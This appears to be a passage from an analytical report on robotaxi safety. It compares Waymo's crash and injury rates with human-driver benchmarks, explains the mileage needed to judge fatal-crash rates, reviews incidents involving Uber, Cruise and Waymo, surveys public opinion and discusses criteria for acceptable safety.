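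| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.17 to 0.34) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.64) |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 (0.26 to 4.14) |

Waymo had only two crashes in Austin, so its true rate there could have been as low as a quarter of the human rate or as high as four times the human rate. The reduction in San Francisco was smaller than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, perhaps partly because the human benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Waymo (2025) also notes that California's police records systematically omit crashes that only damage property. These missing records can't fully explain the smaller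 reduction, because Los Angeles is in California too. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was about three quarters lower than the human rate, but this estimate is based on only five crashes.

The overall ratio changes little after adjusting for the cities where the two groups drove. Los Angeles accounted for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Applying each city's human crash rate to the miles Waymo drove there gives 192 expected crashes and a ratio of 0.33.

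The mix of streets may matter more. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. No one has published mileage by speed limit, so an assessor cannot correct for the difference in streets.

### Cyclists and crashes from behind

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
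| No other vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Side or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Motorcyclist involved | 1 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

Waymo's cars had three crashes involving cyclists in fifty million miles, and the human rate would have produced about 2.5 over the same distance. Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Because that range includes equal rates, fifty million miles were too few to show whether cyclists were safer around these cars.

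Waymo's cars were probably hit from behind less often than human-driven ones, but the uncertainty interval for the ratio of the two rates just reaches 1, which would mean no difference. These crashes matter in mixed traffic because they depend on how other drivers respond to the automated vehicle. Experiments suggest that drivers follow automated cars slightly more closely than human-driven ones, and unexpected braking by the automated car would add to the risk.

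More recent data raise doubts about whether Waymo's cars are hit from behind any less often than human drivers. Waymo reports 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries up to June 2026, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from human drivers. Both figures include crashes in which the car hit another vehicle and crashes in which it was hit. In ordinary two-vehicle crashes of this type, one driver hits the other, so human drivers would be hit in roughly 85 of the 169. If Waymo's cars almost never hit anyone from behind, they were hit in nearly all of the 88, which is about as often as human drivers.

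### Cars with no one aboard

A robotaxi often drives empty between passengers, but a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. No one was aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Twenty-five of those 31 crashes (81%) caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes (55%) of occupied cars.

Driving with no one aboard lowers the injury rate without making the driving any safer. Waymo had 14 crashes with known injuries and seven of unknown severity. If crashes of unknown severity are counted as injury crashes for both groups, Waymo's rate was 75% lower than the human rate. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' did, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and the rate would have been 66% lower. So empty cars explain only a small part of the difference. Waymo also says that airbags deploy whether or not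 anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

Empty trips also add traffic. If robotaxis crash at 0.32 times the human rate per mile, they could drive about three miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before total crashes rose, assuming they did not change how other people drive. Waymo's website puts the break-even point at an 80% increase in overall mileage, which is less favorable to Waymo than this ratio implies.

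### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's latest release, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June in the same four cities and Atlanta. The expected crashes are those human drivers would have over the same distance. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
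| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Waymo counts every crash with an alleged injury, without judging which ones a person would have reported. It then raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. In the post announcing the results, Waymo says that at least 841 people avoided injury. This estimate uses the adjusted rate, and the unadjusted rate would give about 510.

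Waymo also weights the human rate towards the streets where its cars drive most. This is sensible because busy city streets have more crashes per mile than suburban ones, but it has a large effect. Waymo's estimate of the human injury rate in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference, and most of the rest comes from the choice of area and streets.

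An assessor can test the claims by applying the lower IIHS benchmark to Waymo's newer data. Waymo's overall injury rate of 0.67 per million miles is 55% below the IIHS human rate of 1.49, even though Waymo's count includes minor injuries that people might not have reported. For pedestrians, the rate would be about 69% lower. The result for cyclists is less certain, because the IIHS human rate would give about 14 crashes compared with Waymo's nine, a ratio of 0.66 with an interval from 0.34 to 1.26. The IIHS benchmark is probably too low for cyclists, because it includes suburbs where few people cycle. The claim of 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists therefore depends on Waymo's estimate of how dangerous its particular streets are.

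The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, so the true reduction could lie between roughly 85% and 99%. The December 2025 release, which covered 170.7 million miles, also implied three serious crashes. Over the next 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 20 more, and Waymo apparently had none. Waymo's earlier rate would have produced fewer than two over that distance, so having none is not surprising. However, the count for recent months could rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify injuries as serious and lists a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

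### Insurance claims and other checks

Comparisons based on insurance claims don't depend on which crashes are reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall. It had 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so modern safety features explain little of the difference.

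These were liability claims, which people make against whoever they think was responsible, so most crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo would not lead to a claim against Waymo. Claims therefore reflect fault more closely than crash counts do, which may be why the reductions in claims are larger than the 68% reduction in all police-reportable crashes.

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). This limits where an assessor can apply the results, but it does not make the comparison unfair on those roads. Waymo also supplies both the crash reports and the mileage, even for the IIHS study, so the studies are less independent than they look.

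The agreement between methods is still good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver in these cities. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Setting a pass mark for safety involves deciding whether a careful driver would be a better standard.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

None of the crashes in the IIHS study's 50 million Waymo miles was fatal. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crash involvements in 50 million miles and would have a one-in-three chance of having none. The absence of deaths in the study is therefore very weak evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers.

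The chance of no fatal involvement in m million miles is e^(−λm), where λ is the rate per million miles, by the same calculation as for the driver who saw no dangerous error in 30,000 miles. To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is lower than the human one, this chance must be no more than 0.05 at the human rate:

m = −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.00 / 0.02205 = 136 million miles

A fleet whose true fatal crash rate was 80% lower than that of human drivers would still have a 45% chance of being involved in at least one fatal crash over that distance, and each such crash would raise the mileage needed for the comparison.

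| Fatal involvements | Miles needed for 95% confidence of a lower rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

At least two fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo since 2024. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability calls it the first fatal crash involving a Level 4 vehicle with nobody inside. In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into its rear corner, according to the federal report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The impact threw the motorcyclist into the path of another car. OECD's summary *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (September 2026) also mentions a fatal collision, without details,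 which may be one of these two.

Both fatal crashes count regardless of fault, because the human rate also includes drivers who weren't at fault. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal-crash involvements over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet with that rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This suggests Waymo's fatal-crash rate is lower than the human rate, but the evidence falls just short of the usual 95% standard, and a third death would weaken it considerably. Waymo also says it has too few miles to report deaths separately.

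These miles cover many software versions. Waymo drove about 16 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so a new version would take more than eight months to reach 136 million miles, even if it caused no deaths. By then, the company might well have replaced it. An assessor therefore has to use less severe crashes, simulations and tests to judge whether a new version is more dangerous.

### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese operators

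The IIHS study calculated rates only for Waymo because companies do not have to publish their mileage. NHTSA has declined to require it. The agency explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that its reporting system is designed to find defects, not to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can request mileage during an investigation. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey objects that the system is not good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets grow.

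Tesla had reported 18 automated-driving crashes by mid-2026, compared with roughly 697 for Waymo, according to Electrek. The gap mostly reflects how little Tesla's robotaxis had driven. TechSpot reported four crashes in about 250,000 miles early in the service, with a safety monitor in each car. That is 16 crashes per million miles, but with so few crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 41. This range includes Waymo's rate of 7.4 per million for all reported incidents between 2021 and 2024, and the comparison is further limited because the reporting rules had since changed.

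Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, reports that Tesla's fleet had two crashes between mid-June and mid-July 2026, both while the cars were stationary. Without knowing how far the fleet drove, we cannot tell whether its crash rate was low. Tesla also withheld its crash descriptions until 2026, so outsiders could not judge which crashes a human driver would have reported.

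Zoox had ten police-reportable or possibly reportable crashes in the IIHS data. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) lists another five, all involving injuries, between August 2025 and March 2026, some with a test driver aboard. Zoox doesn't publish the mileage needed to convert these counts into a comparable crash rate.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares automated vehicles' mix of crash types with that of human drivers, which does not require mileage data. This can show, for example, that an unusually large share of a company's crashes happen while turning, but not whether its cars crash too often. Side-on collisions made up 17% of Waymo's reportable driverless crashes and 29% of those of Cruise, a competitor that has since closed. Cruise's cars may have been worse at junctions, or they may have had fewer crashes of other kinds. Assessors should also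 check that each report concerns an automated driving system, because NHTSA says companies have sometimes confused these systems with Level 2 assistance.

Chinese operators have driven long distances, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about crashes, so a lack of news is not evidence of safety. An assessor cannot calculate a crash rate for any of these companies or assume that Waymo's rate applies to them.

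### Collisions that the counts miss

In October 2025, a Waymo that was not approved for motorways drove onto one near San Francisco by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, but the pickup crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

The federal rules required a report because the Waymo might have contributed to the crash. But Waymo excludes crashes in which its vehicle made no contact from its comparison with human drivers, because police databases don't list such vehicles. This makes the two counts consistent, but the comparison won't show whether automated vehicles provoke more collisions between other road users than human drivers do.

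Counting crashes by contact alone can also make a fleet look worse. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* shows that a federal report recorded this as a Waymo crash with serious injuries.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that involved an injury or airbag deployment. Only two involved no contact with the Waymo, but the company may never learn of a collision that happens behind its car after it has driven away. In 48 of the 78, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Many of these were plainly the other driver's mistake, since 24 happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In a few others, the Waymo had stopped or braked for no clear reason.

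Minor crashes of this kind have become harder to track. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report a crash in which another vehicle hits theirs if nobody is hurt and the damage is $1,000 or less, unless it meets another condition, such as a vehicle needing a tow. They still have to report it if the automated vehicle does the hitting. Waymo has stopped comparing its minor crashes with human ones because no human database follows this rule. Crash rates also leave out blocked ambulances, traffic jams and near misses.

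An assessor should therefore ask the operator to list separately any crashes that involved its robotaxis without contact, and to search its sensor recordings for vehicles that braked or swerved hard near them. The assessor can also compare all crashes on a street before and after robotaxis arrive, including those between other road users, whoever caused them, with similar streets without robotaxis as a control. This comparison works only where robotaxis make up a large share of traffic. If they drive 1% of the miles and crash 68% less often, total crashes fall by only 0.7%, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation from year to year.

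## Public opinion, publicised incidents and the crash record

Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver in the cities where they operate, but few Americans think driverless cars are safer. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,112 US citizens, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and 7% thought a driverless car was. Most respondents had never been in a driverless car.

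### What people think now

In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report a larger survey of 8,567 US adults, the Transportation Heartbeat of America, conducted in February and March 2026. The table shows its results beside YouGov's, which also cover human-driven cars.

| Situation | Comfortable with driverless cars (Batur and Pendyala) | Feel safe with driverless cars (YouGov) | Feel safe with human drivers only (YouGov) |
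|---|---|---|---|
| Riding as a passenger | 24.7% (alone) | 29% | 81% |
| Walking nearby | 22.0% (or cycling) | 27% | 65% |
| Driving nearby | 24.5% | 31% | 69% |

People are about equally comfortable with riding in a driverless vehicle, walking near one and driving near one, although the dangers differ. Many may be expressing one general attitude in all three answers. Comfort also depends on more than safety, since only 16.1% would be comfortable sharing a driverless ride with strangers.

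Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* reports similar results from 5,119 adults in February 2026: 7% would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 71% not too comfortable or not at all. Having the service nearby does not guarantee acceptance. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used a driverless taxi and most doubted its safety, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

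European surveys show similar unease. In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. In a separate YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 85% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver if price and convenience were the same. Insurance Age's *Allianz* describes an Allianz survey of more than 8,000 people in seven European countries, in which 71% of people in the UK and 64% in Germany had concerns.

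Tang, Yu and Liu surveyed 905 licensed drivers in Wuhan, China, about sharing the road with automated vehicles, and their results complicate the idea that informed people worry less. Among drivers who knew most about the technology, a more favourable attitude was associated with lower perceived safety after controlling for other factors, including intention to use the vehicles. Attitude and intention are usually correlated, and including both in a regression can reverse the sign of one coefficient, so the result needs replicating before anyone bases an information campaign on it.

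### Why riders are more comfortable

In the Heartbeat survey, 72% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of those who had not. Riding may have reassured them, but people who already felt comfortable were also more likely to take a ride. About 7% of adults had ridden, so the percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Out of 1,000 adults | Comfortable riding alone | Neutral or uncomfortable |
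|---|---|---|
| Have ridden | 50 | 20 |
| Have not ridden | 195 | 735 |

About 20% of the comfortable people had taken a ride (50 of 245), compared with 2.6% of the others (20 of 755). If comfortable people were eight times as likely to try a driverless car, the whole gap could arise even if no ride changed anyone's mind. Differences of similar size occur between demographic groups. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over, and people with graduate degrees were almost six times as likely as those with some college education or an associate degree. Younger and more educated people were also more comfortable in general.

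A before-and-after study avoids part of the self-selection problem by comparing people with themselves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *What Drives People to Accept Automated Vehicles?*, gave 300 students a ride in a Level 3 car and found that they trusted it more and considered it more useful afterwards. This suggests that riding has some effect, but the students may have answered politely because the researchers had just given them a ride, and a short supervised trip differs from a commercial one with nobody at the wheel. A better test would offer free robotaxi rides to a random half of a group that included reluctant people, then question both halves several months later. The analysis should include those who refused the ride, because dropping them would reintroduce self-selection.

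### Trends since 2016

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by the American motoring association AAA, has asked about 2,000 drivers a year the same questions. In *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), it reports that trust in Level 2 rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Comfort with fully automated trains also rose, but comfort with robotaxis fell. In 2025, 80.6% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a Level 5 vehicle might malfunction, compared with 47.2% for Level 2. This ranking is unhelpful for safety, because drivers still have to pay attention when using Level 2.

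The sample leaves out people who said they understood little about automation. The comfort questions are also about Level 5 vehicles, which can drive anywhere, whereas existing robotaxis are Level 4. Some of the distrust may therefore concern vehicles that aren't on the market.

The foundation also compared the answers of 316 drivers who took part in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. More than half of those who had preferred Level 4 or 5 now chose a lower level, and about half of those who had preferred Level 0 or 1 chose a higher one. The published percentages imply that the share preferring Level 4 or 5 fell from 34% to 25%, while the share preferring Level 2 rose from 24% to 32%. Partly random answers could explain some of the individual movement towards the middle, since someone who starts at Level 5 can only move down, but random switching in both directions would leave the totals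 roughly unchanged. These drivers are not a representative sample, but the shift agrees with the national trend.

AAA itself has asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

| Survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| 2016 and early 2017 | about 75% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | about 60% |

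The later surveys also let people answer that they were unsure, so the drop between 2018 and 2022 may partly reflect the change in wording. In 2025, 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi, according to AAA Western and Central New York's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

Americans have become more enthusiastic about driverless cars recently. The March 2025 edition of YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 26% were enthusiastic. YouGov found 25% that September, and the figure was 32% by May 2026. Sampling error alone would not normally produce a rise of seven points, but most people were still unenthusiastic.

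### Why people may demand more of machines

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, tried to measure how much safer people want machines to be. They gave 499 people traffic risks of different frequencies and asked whether each was acceptable. Some respondents judged human-driven vehicles and others judged self-driving ones, so nobody was comparing the two directly. For each type of vehicle, the researchers fitted a line relating acceptance to the logarithm of the risk:

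share who accept = a − b × log(frequency)

They then found the frequencies at which the same share of people accepted each type. For people to merely tolerate the risk, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. For half of the respondents to readily accept it, the risk had to be about a hundredth of the existing traffic risk.

The first result is better evidence of a double standard because it compares two groups who answered the same question. The hundredfold figure compares the level of safety people want with present conditions, and they may want human driving to be much safer too. Both figures rely on judgements of very small probabilities, which people find difficult. They also rely on questionnaire answers, whereas someone choosing a taxi also considers the price and the wait.

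Part of the explanation may be that people compare automated vehicles with their own driving. *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful than Our Fellow Drivers?* (Svenson, 1981) found that 88% of a group of American students and 77% of a Swedish group placed themselves in the safer half of their group. *Safer than the Average Human Driver (Who Is Less Safe than Me)?* (Nees, 2019) found the same tendency in an online sample of US drivers. Most wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed they were themselves before they would ride in one, buy one or allow them on public roads.

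Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, studied the psychology behind these demands in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. They attribute the high demands to this flattering view of one's own driving and to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer's judgement even when it performs well. Both proved hard to change. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* summarises two further explanations, stronger outrage at harm caused by machines and a preference for human control even when the outcome is the same. It also cites a 2024 finding by Agarwal and De Freitas that people prefer less automation for themselves than for others. Participants viewed the technology the same way in both cases but rated their own driving above other people's.

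Overconfidence probably explains only a small part of current American opinion on driverless cars. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 72% thought a car they drove themselves was safer than a driverless one, and 65% thought the same of a car driven by an average person. Most respondents would therefore have preferred the human driver even without overrating their own skill. Slotkin (2026) argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people measure new technology against an idealised version of themselves. That may be true, but most Americans also seem to believe that driverless cars are less safe than an ordinary driver.

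People who think they drive more safely than average are not always wrong. Suppose nine drivers each have 0.5 crashes a decade and a tenth driver has 5.5. The average is one crash, and nine of the ten drivers have fewer. The drivers in Svenson's study are harder to defend this way, because only half of a group can be in its safer half. But a sober, careful driver may correctly judge that an automated vehicle with the average crash rate would be less safe than their own driving.

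The evidence on blame is mixed. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Liu and Du (2022) ran four experiments in which 1,045 people read about equivalent crashes caused either by a human driver or by the automated system in the same car. Participants judged the system's crash more harshly, blamed the system and its makers more, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) found that people blamed the machine less than the human when both had made errors. The two results can both hold, because Liu and Du's crashes each involved an error by only one of them. All the crashes were hypothetical, and participants knew exactly who had done what, which is rarely clear in the first news reports of a real crash.

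### Uber, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and the employee supervising the car was looking at a phone.

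At about 44 mph (19.7 m/s), the car would have covered 110 m in 5.6 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s², it needed 28 m to stop, so the crash was avoidable with the information the sensors had already collected.

Uber's test cars had driven roughly three million miles before the fatal crash. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would have about a 6% chance of at least one fatal crash over that distance. The single death is therefore suggestive but weak evidence that Uber's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. The main evidence against Uber's system is the specific faults the investigators found.

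Arizona suspended Uber's testing within days of the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charge against the company. That outcome resembles a survey finding by Awad and colleagues that people blame the driver more than the automated car when both make mistakes, although prosecutors apply legal standards that survey participants do not.

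Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reports that the share of drivers afraid of these vehicles rose from 63% to 73% between late 2017 and spring 2018, and from 49% to 64% among millennials. A Tesla driver's death in a crash that March was one of two incidents whose effects the survey cannot separate. The rise brought fear almost back to its earlier level, since Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars* reports that three quarters of drivers were already afraid before these incidents.

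### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but also hit her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph.

A crash count records this case as one involvement, whether or not the car moves again after the impact. It cannot show that the most clearly avoidable harm came after the impact, or that the software had lost track of a person under the car. Assessors should therefore test what a vehicle does after a collision as well as measure how often it collides.

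California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid federal penalties for incomplete reporting, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. In AAA's national surveys, the share of respondents afraid of self-driving vehicles barely changed, from 68% in early 2023 to 66% in early 2024. The largest recent rise, from 55% to 68%, came before the crash. Automotive Fleet quotes AAA's research director as saying the organisation had not expected such a decline in trust.

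### Waymo, 2026

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between that car and an SUV stopped in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

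Autonomous Vehicle International quotes Waymo as saying that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the car had lost at least 88% of its energy by then. A specialist in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* says that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed, and that many human drivers speed in school zones.

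Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably been exceeding a 15 mph limit moments earlier. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of the 15 mph zone. A car that left the slower zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph over that distance with gentle acceleration, so these figures do not show whether the car broke the 15 mph limit.

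The difference of 2 mph could still have mattered. Braking equally hard over the same distance always removes the same amount from the square of the speed. On Waymo's figures, that amount was at least

17² − 6² = 253

Because 15² is only 225, a car that began braking at the same point from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. A car can therefore react quickly and still be approaching too fast. Five days after the crash, NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the car had driven with appropriate caution, given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby.

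YouGov found more enthusiasm in May than in the previous September, so the crash did not produce a visible national backlash. Enthusiasm might still have risen more without the crash, or fallen in Santa Monica.

### Events that crash rates omit

A vehicle can break a rule that protects people many times before anyone gets hurt. In Atlanta in 2025, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, it passed the bus's extended crossing arm near children who were getting off, and then the extended stop arm on the other side. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that Waymo's later recall filing included no collisions from such incidents, so they would not have appeared in Waymo's crash rate.

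Waymo said it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

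Incidents continued after the update, so it did not eliminate the problem, but they do not show whether it helped. If, hypothetically, the fleet drove 25 million miles in the period before the update and 100 million after it, and 60% of the incidents came after, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than 60%. Even the true mileage would be a poor basis for comparison because school buses do not run in the holidays. NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period. A lack of citations is also weak evidence, because police and bus cameras do not catch every violation.

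In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The crash record also omits blocked emergency vehicles, so it will not show the injury of a patient whose ambulance arrives late. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work.

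On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated dark junctions as four-way stops, but some sent confirmation requests to remote staff faster than the staff could answer them. Cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service. Slotkin points out that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash or injury, while human drivers kill about 115 people on an average day in the United States. The national death toll is a poor comparison for one company's performance in one city on one evening. It also leaves out the danger that a fleet sharing the same software and support staff can block many streets at once, just when emergency crews need them.

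An assessor can give each of these events its own rate.

| Event | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus | Violations per 1,000 stopped buses encountered |
| Entering closed roadworks | Entries per 1,000 closures encountered |
| Blocking an emergency vehicle | Encounters with a delay, and the minutes lost |
| Stopping in a power cut | Minutes of blocked lane per dark junction, and the largest number of cars stuck at once |

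### When worry carries information

Public worry is most useful when it identifies a fault that somebody can check. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 53% named difficulty with unexpected situations as a disadvantage of driverless taxis. The incidents involving school buses, roadworks and the power cut all support that concern. Local video of the Atlanta bus prompted the federal inquiry long before a crash rate could have revealed the problem. Reports from bus drivers, fire crews and crossing guards deserve particular attention because these people see the same risky situations repeatedly.

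Worry is a poor guide to average crash rates. YouGov found that 34% of Americans expected widespread driverless cars to increase traffic casualties and 21% expected a decrease. Waymo's record points towards a decrease for cars like its own on similar streets. But respondents were judging driverless cars in general, including those of companies that publish no mileage, so the 29% who were unsure gave a reasonable answer. The belief that every driverless car is more dangerous than an average driver goes against the best available evidence.

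An assessor can distinguish general distrust of automated vehicles from concern about a specific hazard by checking whether the worry varies with risk. If people distrust a company with a good safety record as much as one with a poor record, they are probably judging the technology as a whole. Complaints that cluster at one junction or begin after a software update are worth investigating even when crashes remain rare. The number of complaints alone is less useful, because a widely shared video can multiply reports of a single event.

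Low levels of worry should also be checked against measured risk. About one in five people in the Heartbeat survey said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, and people who had ridden in a self-driving car were roughly three times as likely to say so as those who had not. People who become confident around one company's cars may be wrong to feel as confident around another's.

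## Setting the pass mark

Whether a fleet's crash rate passes depends on the acceptance criterion, and the same record can pass one criterion and fail another.

### Four criteria

The easiest criterion to apply is a lower crash rate per mile than the average driver's, because crash databases and mileage statistics supply the benchmark. The EU regulation's definition of unreasonable risk uses a version of this criterion. But the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a system could pass while driving worse than most sober people.

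Britain and the UN ask for a system at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. In its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK Department for Transport argues that this is a higher standard than the average driver's. But no database records how often careful and competent drivers crash, so somebody has to construct the benchmark. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, also considered a third standard, a human driver who never causes a crash through their own fault. All the respondents they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but respondents disagreed about how much safer.

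A broader test, often called a positive risk balance, is whether the vehicles reduce harm overall. It counts harm to everyone, including harm from extra traffic and from changes in how other people drive. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes this test as a second aim, which is that roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. A fleet can be safer than the average driver and still fail this test if its empty trips add enough traffic. The test is hard to apply mainly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the fleet.

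Absence of unreasonable risk is the criterion in the car industry's safety standards, the UN and EU rules and Waymo's own approvals. It covers dangers that a crash rate may not yet show, such as a security flaw. But it does not specify how much risk is unreasonable, so in practice one of the other criteria has to set the limit.

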